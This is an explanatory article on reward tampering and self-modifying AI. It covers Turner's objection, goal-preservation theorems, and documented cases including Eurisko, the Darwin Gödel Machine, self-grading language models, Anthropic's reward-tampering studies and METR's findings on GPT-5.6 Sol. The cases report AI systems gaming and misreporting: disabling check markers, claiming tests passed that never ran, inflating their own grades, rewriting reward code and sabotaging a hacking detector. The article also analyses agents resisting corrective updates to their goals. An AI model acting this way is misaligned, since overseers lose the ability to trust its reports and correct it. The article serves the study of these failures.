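### Turner's objection

AI researcher Alex Turner disputes that training an agent with reward makes it seek reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. By this definition, a warehouse robot trained to fill shelves is a reward optimizer only if it would leave a shelf unfilled to get more reward, no matter how much reward it collected in training.

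His essay is about model-free policy-gradient algorithms, which let a neural network act and then adjust its weights so that actions that preceded high reward become more likely in similar situations. "Model-free" means that the algorithm does not plan with an explicit model of the world. The algorithm uses reward to calculate how to change the network, but the network itself need not represent reward or choose actions in order to get it.

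Turner gives the example of a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is probably processing rubbish and bins at that moment, so training strengthens those computations. The robot might later learn that the button triggers this training. It could then predict that pressing the button would train it to press the button more often, but nothing in its training has made it prefer that result. If it values clearing rubbish, it has a reason to leave the button alone.

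Some reinforcement-learning algorithms provably converge on the policy with the most reward. Turner argues that these proofs don't apply to real agents, because they assume far more exploration than a real agent could survive. An agent that tried every action even once would soon destroy itself.

He also rejects the argument that because training selects for high reward, it selects for agents that seek reward. He points out that evolution selected for reproductive fitness but didn't produce people who make fitness their aim. And if an agent gets reward only when it reaches a red goal, training selects just as strongly for reaching the goal, or for reaching red things, as for seeking reward.

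This reply holds only if the agent can't tamper with its reward during training. If the agent could press its own reward button, pressing it would earn more reward than reaching the goal, so training would favour a policy that pressed it. Turner accepts a version of this argument. He says an agent that happened to press the button early in training would become more likely to press it again, and he recommends keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do. So even on his account, there is a reason to restrict an agent's access to its evaluator, at least early in training.

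### Which systems each argument covers

Much of the dispute comes from people discussing different systems. A reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the network to get more reward, so reward is the algorithm's target in that sense. That doesn't mean the trained network also aims at reward, though it may.

The formal results of Ring and Orseau, Everitt and colleagues, and Cohen and colleagues cover agents that compare plans by predicted reward or utility. Turner agrees that AIXI, one such agent, would wirehead, but he doubts that any real training process leads towards AIXI. According to the forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern disagreed with Turner, replying that reward is the optimisation target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The clearest candidates are algorithms that plan with a model of the world, which Turner's main argument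 does not cover.

Even a planner will tamper only if its model includes a way to do so. A chess program searches through possible moves on a board, and none of the moves in its model changes the program that scores the game. Turner expects that a search of this type that uses a neural network to evaluate positions would not optimise reward. He thinks the most important factor is probably how much of a system's computation comes from search while it is running. A general-purpose agent with access to its own computer could search over a much wider set of actions, including changes to its evaluator.

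Turner's objection is strongest for a network that starts with no knowledge of reward and learns by policy gradients to do one task. It weakens as agents become more general. The theorem by Richens and colleagues implies that a sufficiently general agent has learned a predictive model, even if it was trained with a model-free algorithm. Such an agent might be able to foresee the effects of tampering, although the theorem does not show that it would value those effects.

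Developers train language models to predict huge amounts of text before applying reinforcement learning, so the models have already learned what reward is when that stage begins. In a later essay, Turner withdraws his argument that an agent would learn about reward too late for it to become the agent's main goal. He now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did in 2022. A model might pick up from its training text the idea that clever AIs always pursue reward, and come to act accordingly. Reinforcement learning could also strengthen any reward-seeking thoughts the model already has.

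He still predicts that standard reinforcement learning will not turn a model into a reward optimizer unless developers instruct or train it to be one. He would accept that he was wrong if a published result showed that standard training had led a system to choose higher reward over completing the task more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, so tricks such as hard-coding the expected test answers would not count.

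Turner says that the "reward hacking" seen in language models so far consists almost entirely of such tricks, and he cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model very rarely altered its reward function. Critics reply that a model that optimises reward would be expected to use these tricks. A model's written reasoning may not settle the disagreement. A model that writes about getting a higher reward might value reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, but it might also be repeating what it has read about AI or using "reward" loosely to mean doing well.

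## Would a capable agent avoid harmful changes without being restrained?

Some agents would. If an agent can foresee how a change to itself will affect its later behaviour, and judges the result by its current goals, it has a reason to refuse any change that would make it pursue those goals less well. But it has the same reason to preserve its goals even if they are bad. This reason alone also does not protect the sensors, memory and programs that supply the agent with information.

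### Omohundro's chess machine

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) expected sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to have several tendencies, including a tendency to preserve their utility functions, unless something explicitly counteracted them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the same paper, he explains that changes to a system's own software or hardware matter more than other actions because they affect its entire future. A better learning algorithm has lasting benefits, but even a subtle change to the system's goals does lasting damage, as measured by the goals it had before. He therefore expects such systems to study themselves in detail before changing anything.

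Omohundro's example is a chess machine whose utility is the total number of games it will win. It keeps count of its wins in memory, and it could raise the count without playing. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he argues that the machine would first consider a version of itself that did this. It would predict that this version wins no extra games and spends its time on the counter instead of on chess. The machine would therefore reject the change and work to prevent it.

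The argument depends on what the utility function refers to. Omohundro says in the talk that if the machine's goal were to maximize the number in the counter, it would simply increase the number. The goal has to be about games of chess, and the machine's model of the world has to represent "games" and "winning" correctly. His argument does not show how to build or train a machine with such a goal.

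He also allows three exceptions. A utility function could refer to itself, for example by rewarding the time when the function stored in the machine equals zero. A function that took up a lot of memory might be worth trimming. And an agent in a conflict might add a desire for retribution to its goals and show its opponent this change, since a credible threat could deter an attack. The last exception is the most relevant in practice, because it means an agent's dealings with others can give it a reason to change its goals.

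Daniel Dewey made a more general version of the argument in 2011, in another passage that Yampolskiy quotes. His agent ranks its possible future histories by its current utility function. It could replace that function or falsify its memories, but a history in which it did so would probably rank low by the current function. Tampering with sensors is harder to rule out. Dewey answers that the history would contain evidence of the tampering, and a properly designed utility function would then treat the sensor readings as unreliable. For the warehouse robot, the history would include taping a photograph over its own lens. The designers would still have to write a function that recognises tampering, including forms they had not thought of.

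Hibbard defines the agent's goals in terms of its model of the world. He compares the agent to a person who avoids an addictive drug because it would change how they feel about their goals without bringing about what they now want. He admits that under this approach the utility function has no simple mathematical expression. Yampolskiy argues that some people take such drugs anyway because people have no explicit reward function and often lack a goal to which they are firmly committed. If he is right, the comparison supports Hibbard's conclusion only for agents whose goals are as firm as the theory assumes.

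### Ignorant and realistic agents

Everitt and colleagues found that Omohundro's argument works only if the agent meets two conditions. It must judge the future by its present utility function, and it must foresee how a change to itself will affect its later actions. A hedonistic agent, which judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then, fails the first condition. An ignorant agent meets the first but not the second, and a realistic agent meets both.

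The ignorant agent values an action a, taken after the history h, as

Q(h, a) = E[u_now(h′) + γV(h′, π_now)]

and the realistic agent values it as

Q(h, a) = E[u_now(h′) + γV(h′, π_next)]

The symbols h′, E and γ mean the same as in the hedonistic agent's formula, and u_now is the agent's present utility function. V(h′, π) is the value, measured by u_now, of letting the policy π choose all later actions. The ignorant agent assumes that its present policy, π_now, will keep choosing its actions. The realistic agent uses π_next, the policy it will have after the action.

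The chess agent from the previous section, which averages 0.6 a step and has a discount factor of 0.9, could type a command that made its utility function always return 1. In the model, it can also make a normal move in the same step, so that step still scores 0.6 by its present utility function. After that, it would have no reason to win. If it then averaged only 0.1 a step by the present function, its play from the next step on would be worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.

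| Agent | Value of honest play | Value of typing the command | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Types the command |
| Ignorant | 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 6 | Has no preference |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5 | Plays honestly |

By Theorem 15, an ignorant agent assigns the same value to two plans that take the same actions in the world but change the agent differently, because it predicts the same future for both. It has no reason to seek or avoid damage to itself, so it might install a useless policy or wreck its own circuits. Everitt and colleagues expect this fault in agents whose designers assumed that actions can never affect the agent itself.

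*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* suggests that reinforcement learners which do not model themselves may be unable to become superintelligent, because they can't protect or improve their own hardware. Tomasik (2014) speculates that agents may avoid wireheading either because they are too limited to discover how or because they are smart enough to see what they would lose by it. If he is right, the agents most at risk are those of intermediate ability, which can find a harmful change but can't foresee its effects.

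### What Theorem 16 proves

Theorem 16 concerns a realistic agent that starts out choosing the best available action at every step. No matter how the agent modifies itself, each later policy will choose actions as good as those the original policy would have chosen, as judged by the original utility function.

The proof starts with an agent whose current policy chooses optimally. Suppose the agent is considering a new policy that would act worse after some percept. The agent gives every percept some probability, so the new policy has a lower expected value than the current one. An agent that chooses optimally would therefore not install it. Any policy it does install must also choose optimally, so the same reasoning applies at every later step.

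Hibbard had proved earlier that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues prove the stronger result that no optimal policy makes a harmful change, even if it breaks ties at random. Their result applies only to situations the agent actually reaches, since a later policy could be badly wrong about situations that never arise. They let the agent make any change at any time, which is more freedom than any real system would have, and they do not require the utility function to punish self-modification.

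That last feature matters because some changes are useful. If a faster processor raised the chess agent's average from 0.6 to 0.7 from the next step on, installing it would be worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.9, against 6 without it, so a realistic agent would install it. The theorem does not cover this case, because an agent that already chooses perfectly cannot gain from thinking faster. The formula still shows that an agent that cares about its goals has a reason to accept hardware upgrades that serve them, rather than a reason to avoid hardware changes in general.

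Everitt and colleagues define realistic agents as ones that maximise their original utility function, so they call it "nearly tautological" that such agents perform well as measured by that function. The practical difficulty is building an agent that fits the definition.

### What the theorem leaves out

A realistic agent may still tamper with its percepts. The chess agent's utility function returns the latest reward, so altering the chess program to send a reward of 1 at every step would be worth 10 by that function. Preserving the agent's goal doesn't prevent this, because the goal is the reward.

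The theorem also doesn't help if the first utility function was wrong, because a realistic agent would then preserve the wrong goal. Suppose the warehouse robot's function counts every carton on the shelf, full or empty, and the robot scores 0.9 a step by shelving empty ones. Its designers prepare an update that counts only full boxes. After the update, the robot would score only 0.5 a step by the old function. With a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the old function is worth 9, and accepting the update is worth 0.9 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.4. A realistic robot would therefore resist the update, and would give up as much as 3.6 in utility to block it.

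Some designers want an agent to learn its goals from people over time. If that learning replaces the utility function the agent starts with, a realistic agent will want to stop learning and keep the goals it has. Everitt and colleagues add that the agent may remove its own tendency to explore, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers the utility it expects. It could then be stuck with false beliefs about the world.

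The theory also assumes that the agent has a single, clear utility function. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, describes AIs with a mixture of drives, some of which might conflict. Such an AI would correct what it saw as flaws, using whatever drives governed its behaviour while it reflected. It might then discard any partly humane goals that training had given it. Omohundro also expects advanced systems to clarify their goals before they protect them. So even if an AI would eventually protect its goals, they might not be the ones it had when people last examined it.

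### When a change to the agent changes what it observes

The proof of Theorem 16 assumes that the agent's next percept depends on what has happened in the world, not on how the agent has modified itself. Everitt and colleagues call this assumption modification-independence. They describe it as mainly technical, and reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity.

Changes to an agent's hardware can easily alter the observations and rewards it receives. If the warehouse robot fits itself with a better camera, it will see different images of the same shelf. If it overwrites the memory cell that holds its reward, that single action modifies the robot and changes its later rewards. In the chess example, a self-modification that left the agent's play unchanged but fixed every later reward at 1 would be worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6, compared with 6 for honest play.

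A realistic agent would still maximise its present utility function in these cases, so the formula for its choices still works. But it no longer follows that leaving itself unchanged is optimal. For an agent that maximises reward, the changes that benefit it now include reward tampering.

Damage to the agent's memory is a further problem, because the model's policies and utility functions take the agent's complete history as input and assume that the record is intact. Dewey's answer to sensor tampering also depends on an intact record. If a fault or a careless upgrade damaged it, a utility function that penalised covering the camera could no longer separate accurate images from false ones.

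### Whisky and gold

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced a simple test of whether a learning agent avoids damaging itself. The agent walks across a small grid towards a gold coin, and a flask of whisky stands in its path. Drinking the whisky gives a small reward but raises the agent's exploration rate, so it takes most of its later steps at random. The designers want it to walk around the flask and reach the gold quickly and reliably.

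The test shows that a standard learning method can reproduce the ignorant agent's mistake. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the best available action will follow it. It therefore assumes that an agent that has drunk the whisky will still go straight to the gold, so the drink appears to add reward with no drawback. A method that estimates the value of what the agent will actually do, including random steps, can learn that the whisky reduces later reward.

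Later researchers varied the test. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) used a four-by-two grid in which a random action replaced the agent's choice 90 per cent of the time after it drank the whisky. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gave its agent a written description that called the whisky an "item" worth 5 points and did not mention its effect, so the agent had to discover the danger through experience.

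This is closer to a real system's situation than Theorem 16, which assumes that the agent already knows what each modification will do. Everitt and colleagues list removing that assumption as an important next step. But learning from experience works in a gridworld because the agent can start again after a bad episode, and an agent that ruined its own processor might not get a second attempt.

### How often would an agent misjudge a change?

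Yampolskiy objects that no agent can predict the effects of its changes perfectly. In an example from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want anyone killed. Yampolskiy points out that this Gandhi knows exactly what the pill does, whereas a real agent would have to predict the effects of a change and might get them wrong.

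He then supposes that an agent judges changes to its reward function with 99 per cent accuracy. He concludes that a superintelligent machine, which would make trillions of decisions a second, would go astray as soon as someone turned it on.

If an agent judges each change with 99 per cent accuracy and its errors are independent, its chance of judging 100 changes correctly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. But errors in judging similar changes may well share a cause. In the extreme case, there is a 1 per cent chance that the agent's reasoning has a flaw that makes it wrong about all 100 changes, and otherwise it is right about all of them. Its average accuracy would still be 99 per cent, but its chance of judging all 100 correctly would also be 99 per cent.

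The calculation also counts every error as harmful, but an agent that wrongly rejects a useful change only misses an improvement. Most of an agent's decisions aren't about modifying itself. An agent that knew its judgement was imperfect could also make few changes, test each one on a copy, and keep the old version. Two independent checks that each missed 1 per cent of bad changes would together miss one in 10,000, though two checks by the same system would probably miss some of the same ones.

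Even so, Yampolskiy is right that a fixed error rate becomes dangerous if an agent keeps modifying itself. The agent would need an error rate of about one in 100 million to have a 99 per cent chance of making a million independent changes without a mistake. A mistake about goals is also especially hard to undo, because the altered agent may no longer want to undo it.

His second objection is that an agent which fully understood its own design might realise that its real aim is to fulfil goals in general, and so switch to easier ones. But this in effect assumes that the agent is hedonistic. A realistic agent would judge the switch by its current goal and find that adopting an easier one would do nothing to achieve it.

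### Small errors that grow

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied how much damage imperfect choices can do. Their main case is an agent whose choices fall short of the best possible by at most ε in expected discounted utility, judged from the moment it starts. If it can modify itself, the utility it stands to lose from step t onwards can be as high as

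min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

A loss of δ at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) × δ at the start, because the agent discounts the future. That amount cannot exceed ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1). The second term is the most the agent could ever lose.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and ε is 0.1, so the agent begins within 1 per cent of the maximum value of 10. The possible loss is about 1 by step 23 and the full 10 by step 45. A modification that ruined the agent 44 steps later would have seemed almost harmless when the agent chose it. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the same ε, the possible loss reaches its maximum only at step 689. Agents that care less about the future can therefore deteriorate faster.

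Whether this matters depends on why the designers made the agent discount. If they cared little about step 45, they would have lost almost nothing by their own standard. Tětek and colleagues suggest that designers more often use discounting to make planning easier, even though they care about the long term.

Tětek and colleagues also examined agents that choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function or model of the world, or the wrong discount factor. These agents lose no more with self-modification than without it, because they never install a policy that they consider worse. Their losses can still be substantial. With a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 0.01 in the utility function can cause a loss of up to 0.2 out of 10, and an error of the same size in the model's probabilities can cause a loss of up to about 1.65.

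The mistaken judgements Yampolskiy describes are closest to the errors that grow in Tětek and colleagues' model. The agent's beliefs in this model are about its percepts, so misjudging what a new policy will do is a failure of choice rather than a false belief about the world. The result describes the worst case, so such agents need not all deteriorate. The model also lets the agent rewrite itself without limit and gives people no way to correct it. Tětek and colleagues leave open whether an agent that could reason explicitly about its own limits would be more reluctant to modify itself.

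### A module that corrupts its own ratings

In these models, the agent is a single decision-maker. Stuart Armstrong's forum post *Superintelligence and wireheading* instead describes an AI made of several modules. One generates plans, another predicts their results, a third rates the predicted results, and a decision module picks the highest-rated plan. The AI as a whole has goals about the real world.

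If the decision module becomes very good at predicting the ratings and starts to act as though high ratings were its own goal, it might choose plans that make the rating module give inflated scores later, or that rewire it. It would then have a reason to protect the corrupted module, just as a wireheading agent protects its reward.

A commenter on the post asks why anyone would train the decision module to raise its future ratings instead of making the current decision well. The case depends on which of these the module is trained to do. If the decision module only picks the plan with the highest rating now, a plan to rewire the rating module will score badly, because the rating module that scores it is still uncorrupted. If designers trained the decision module by reinforcement learning on its total ratings over time, the ratings would be its reward, and it could have the same reason to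 tamper as any other reward maximiser. An AI that behaves like a realistic agent overall could therefore contain a decision module that behaves like a reward maximiser.

### Would an AI avoid improving itself?

Omohundro expects capable systems to improve themselves while protecting their goals. The legal scholar Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI able to improve itself would usually choose not to, because the improved system might not share its goals. He extends the usual argument for why people should be wary of more capable AIs to AIs themselves.

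In his example, an AI learns to make paper clips by bending metal. During training it comes to value the bending itself, although its programmed objective rewards any paper clip. It then trains a more capable successor on the same objective. The successor discovers that casting paper clips is more efficient, and comes to value casting. This is an improvement by the programmed objective, but the first AI has created a rival for its metal. Copying the programmed objective does not preserve the first AI's learned values, which are spread across billions of parameters it can't interpret.

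Salib expects AIs to gain three abilities in this order: recognising the risk from improved AI, improving AI, and aligning an improved AI with their own goals. Most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will pause at roughly human level, at least if the AIs get to decide.

The argument uses the same reasoning as a realistic agent, but adds uncertainty about whether a change will preserve the agent's goals. Suppose an upgrade would raise the chess agent's average from 0.6 to 0.9 if its goals survived, and lower it to 0.1 if they did not. If p is the probability that they survive, the upgrade is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × (1 + 8p). This exceeds 6, the value of not upgrading, when p is above 62.5 per cent. The risk Salib describes is a reason for caution, but an agent would still accept a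 large enough gain at low enough risk. It would also have less to lose if it expected people to replace it soon.

If Anyone Builds It argues, to the contrary, that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. It also suggests that an AI might work out how to build one that is easier to understand, which would weaken Salib's assumption that alignment remains hard.

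Salib excludes tools that people use to improve AI, so the use of AI in chip design and coding does not refute his argument. The exclusion also means that his argument gives no assurance about improvement that companies direct. An AI that is reluctant to improve itself would not necessarily be safe either. Salib suggests that such AIs might stop people from building more capable systems by corrupting data, adding bugs to code or damaging hardware.

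Salib's argument is weakest for hardware. A faster processor leaves the AI's weights unchanged, so the AI does not first have to work out how to pass on its goals. Salib sees this as a limited, low-risk form of self-improvement, partly because people would have time to notice an AI building a chip factory. They would have far less time to notice it renting more servers. He also warns that a mind running much faster might develop new priorities, as a sped-up copy of a human brain probably would. This threatens the AI's goals less directly than retraining does, and an AI might well accept the risk in exchange for more computing power.

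## What have real AI systems done when they could influence their own evaluation?

Several AI systems have raised their scores without doing the work the scores were meant to measure. Rules within a system have taken credit for other rules' discoveries, and systems have removed the evidence a check relied on, given themselves top marks and read hidden tests. In most of the documented cases, the process that trained the system or searched for better versions of it rewarded this behaviour. None of these systems altered its hardware.

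### Eurisko

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, conceived Eurisko in 1976. He wanted the program to discover new concepts and new heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding more concepts. It stored both as units with labelled slots. One slot held the unit's worth, a number from 0 to 1,000 that reflected how useful the unit had been. Another held the name of the person or heuristic that had created it. Because heuristics were stored as units, one heuristic could examine and rewrite another.

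Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, reports that H59, one of the first heuristics the program wrote, quickly reached a worth of 999. He could not see why it scored so highly until he monitored it closely and found that whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture with a high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The journalist Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, adds that H59 performed no useful function.

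H59, a rule in Eurisko, tampered with the evaluator by falsifying the records behind its own rating. This benefited only H59 and made Eurisko as a whole perform worse, because Eurisko now gave a high rating to a useless heuristic. Armstrong's imagined AI, whose decision module corrupts the module that rates its plans, has the same weakness. But H59 did not need to plan anything, because Eurisko generated many rules and favoured those with high ratings, including a rule that raised its own.

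Lenat found this type of cheating particularly hard to prevent. Eurisko's rules had full access to its code, so they could also have altered any safeguard he added. He eventually moved a small amount of code to a protected "meta-level" that the rest of the program could not modify. According to Yampolskiy, this separated the code for the reward function from the code that Eurisko could change. Besides protecting the formula for worth, the meta-level would have had to control which rules could write in the creator slots, since H59 never touched the formula.

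Yampolskiy also quotes Lenat's recollection of a different failure. Lenat would leave Eurisko running overnight and often find in the morning that it had shut itself off. It had changed its own rules of judgement so that making no errors counted as much as making productive discoveries. Eurisko could then meet the new standard by shutting off, because a program that isn't running makes no errors.

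In this case Eurisko modified its own goals, much as a hedonistic agent would install an easier utility function. But a hedonistic agent makes the change because it foresees the higher score, while in Lenat's account Eurisko changed its standard before it found that inactivity would satisfy it. Eurisko also did nothing to protect the new standard, so Lenat could undo the change the next morning.

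Eurisko damaged itself in other ways. When Lenat gave it descriptions of functions in Lisp, the language he had written it in, it occasionally improved its own code but more often introduced bugs. It also discovered how to overwrite data attached to some of Lisp's basic symbols, which destroyed the environment it was running in. Another new heuristic was to delete every machine-written heuristic, and by luck it was among the first that Eurisko deleted.

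Eurisko also exploited scoring rules it could not change. Lenat used it to design fleets for Traveller, a war game in which a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 crew members and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and had no effect on the fighting. Its fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and in 1982, after the organisers had changed the rules. Lenat wanted to win, so he counted such loopholes as successes, but the program had no way to distinguish them from unwanted loopholes in its own scoring.

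H59 and the nights of inactivity were unintended, but both were possible because Eurisko could rewrite what it was judged by. Lenat was also part of the evaluator. During the work on Traveller, he reviewed the results after about every 12 hours of running time, deleted heuristics he considered invalid and rewarded those he liked. He discovered what H59 was doing when he looked into why its score was so high.

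### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Language models have since made self-rewriting programs much more effective. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts with a single coding agent, made up of a fixed language model and a Python program that gives the model its tools and instructions. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. The new system tests its changes instead of proving that they are improvements.

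In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those that score well and have few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its attempts at coding tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code, which produces a child agent. The system tests the child on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still run and edit code. The agents cannot change the rules for choosing parents or managing the archive.

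After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, up from 20 per cent for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves better tools, such as an editor that could replace one passage instead of overwriting a whole file. They had also learned to attempt a task several times and choose the best solution.

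These gains don't appear to come mainly from tricks specific to one test. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score, although it had never encountered that test. When Zhang and colleagues replaced its language model with a newer one, it solved 59.5 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, while the original agent solved 19 per cent with the same model.

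The cheating occurred in a separate experiment. The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without using the tool. In one case it wrote that a set of tests had passed when it had never run them. Zhang and colleagues gave the system the task of fixing this fault. The agent's program added special markers to the log whenever the model really used a tool. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call, and a checking function lowered the agent's score from a maximum of 2.

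One agent reached a score of 1.67 over 150 rounds by honest means, which included deleting false tool calls from the model's output. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after two modifications. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the checking function could no longer find any imitated markers even though the model still invented tool calls.

This agent tampered with the information that reached its evaluator by modifying its own program, which included the code that wrote the markers. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking function from the agents during self-modification, and they report that cheating was more frequent when the function was not hidden. Lenat's remedy therefore protected only part of the evaluator. It kept the agent from reaching the calculation of its score, but not from editing the evidence used in that calculation.

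It is unclear whether the agent meant to defeat the check. The agent wrote in a code comment that its new code uses a structured format "instead of text markers", but a programmer tidying up a log might write the same thing. The selection process would favour the change either way. If each new version had a 1 per cent chance of accidentally disabling the check, the chance that at least one of 150 versions would do so is 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 78 per cent. That version would then receive a high score and probably be chosen as a parent.

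The experiment created an incentive to cheat by selecting agents on a score they could influence, although the instruction to leave the markers alone forbade it. People found the problem because the archive recorded every change, so they could compare the agent's code before and after.

Later projects have mostly extended this method rather than repeated the experiment. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. Each part that becomes editable gives designers another place to check for ways a system could influence its score,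 even if that part, like this procedure, isn't the evaluator.

### Models that grade their own work

Some methods of training language models use a model's judgement of its own answers. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested what happens when that judgement sets the reward. They first proved a result about an agent that can always manipulate its reward to get the maximum of 1. If honest work earns at most r on average at any step, where r is less than 1, manipulation is worth at least 1 − r more than honest work at that step, however much the agent discounts the future. For example, if honest work earns at most 0.6, the advantage of manipulation is at least 0.4.

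This result concerns an agent that already chooses perfectly. Africa and Ting tested whether ordinary training would push real models towards the same behaviour. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much of the wording matches a reference summary.

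Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. Training used REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm of the type that Turner's essay discusses. In two of the three training conditions, the model answered and then graded its answer, and training adjusted both steps. These two conditions used the same prompt and differed only in whether the grade set the reward.

Grade inflation is the average grade a model gives itself minus its average accuracy, with both on a scale from 0 to 1.

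| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward | Inflation on summaries | Inflation on film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external score | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Honest | Yes | An external score | About 0.55 | Near zero or negative |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade | About 0.92 | About 0.20 |

When Llama was trained to write summaries with its own grade as the reward, it learned to give very poor summaries almost full marks. Its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20.

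On summaries, separating the grade from the reward reduced the inflation by about 0.37, so control over the reward accounts for roughly two-fifths of the total. Africa and Ting attribute the rest to overconfidence that the models show even when their grades don't affect their reward. Part of it may also come from the scoring method, because a good summary can receive a low ROUGE score if its wording differs from the reference. A model that fairly gave such a summary a high grade would then appear overconfident.

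Africa and Ting conclude that this behaviour is worst on ambiguous tasks. They suggest that honest work on such tasks has a lower expected reward, which makes the certain reward from inflating the grade more attractive. A simpler explanation also fits the numbers. A model that always gives itself a grade of 1 has an inflation of 1 minus its accuracy. If one such model gets 80 per cent of film reviews right and another scores 8 per cent on summaries, their inflation will be 0.20 and 0.92, even though both manipulate their grades to the same extent.

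Mistral still answered 75 per cent of the arithmetic questions correctly when the grade it gave itself set the reward. Africa and Ting suggest that a sufficiently capable model may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward that add together. Because a correct answer earned nothing extra in this condition, it seems more likely that Mistral could already do arithmetic and that 500 rounds of training did not erase the skill.

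The models changed only their answers, since the grade was part of the text they produced. The experiment had put them in charge of the evaluator, so they did not have to break into it, and the training rewarded high grades directly. The result fits Turner's account, in which reward strengthens whatever behaviour led to it. A model that happened to give itself a high grade became more likely to do so again. The result does not show that the models had come to seek reward, or that they would look for such an opportunity elsewhere. Africa and Ting also warn that more capable models might inflate their grades even when the grades don't affect reward, for example to influence whether a developer releases them.

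### Anthropic's two studies

In 2024, the AI developer Anthropic tested whether a language model that had learned minor forms of cheating would go on to tamper with its reward. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained the model on a series of tasks that it could cheat on. It could earn reward in the early tasks by agreeing with a user's political views, and in a later one by altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. The researchers then gave it access to what looked like the code for its own training, including the file that calculated its reward. In the example that Anthropic published, the user asked the model not to modify the reward function.

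The model rewrote the reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14 per cent. In seven of those trials, it also changed the tests that might have revealed the edit. A comparison model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times, so the earlier training made a difference. When the researchers retrained the first model not to cheat on the early tasks, it tampered less often but did not stop.

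This is much closer to the wireheading described in theory than the self-grading experiment is, because the model edited the evaluator itself without having been trained to make that particular edit. But the researchers built the series of tasks to encourage cheating, and even then the model tampered about once in 700 trials.

In a second Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks. They then trained it on tasks from the company's real training process where they knew that cheating would work. One trick exploited the evaluator by making the test program exit early with a success signal. Another tampered with the evaluator by altering the software that reported the test results.

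The model learned to cheat, and its behaviour also worsened where cheating earned it nothing. When researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12 per cent of cases. In about half of its answers to a simple question about its goals, its reasoning included plans to appear better behaved than it was. The sabotage matters most here because a weak detector would have made later cheating harder to catch, although the test did not reward the model for weakening it.

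The researchers encouraged the initial cheating by describing the tricks and choosing tasks on which they worked, but they did not train the model to sabotage the detector. When the training prompts described cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated on more than 99 per cent of the tasks, but its broader misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. How a model behaves after learning to cheat therefore depends partly on whether it has learned that cheating is allowed.

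### GPT-5.6 Sol

These studies set out to produce cheating, but METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, encountered it while trying to measure something else. In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Its report does not give the rate as a percentage.

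METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

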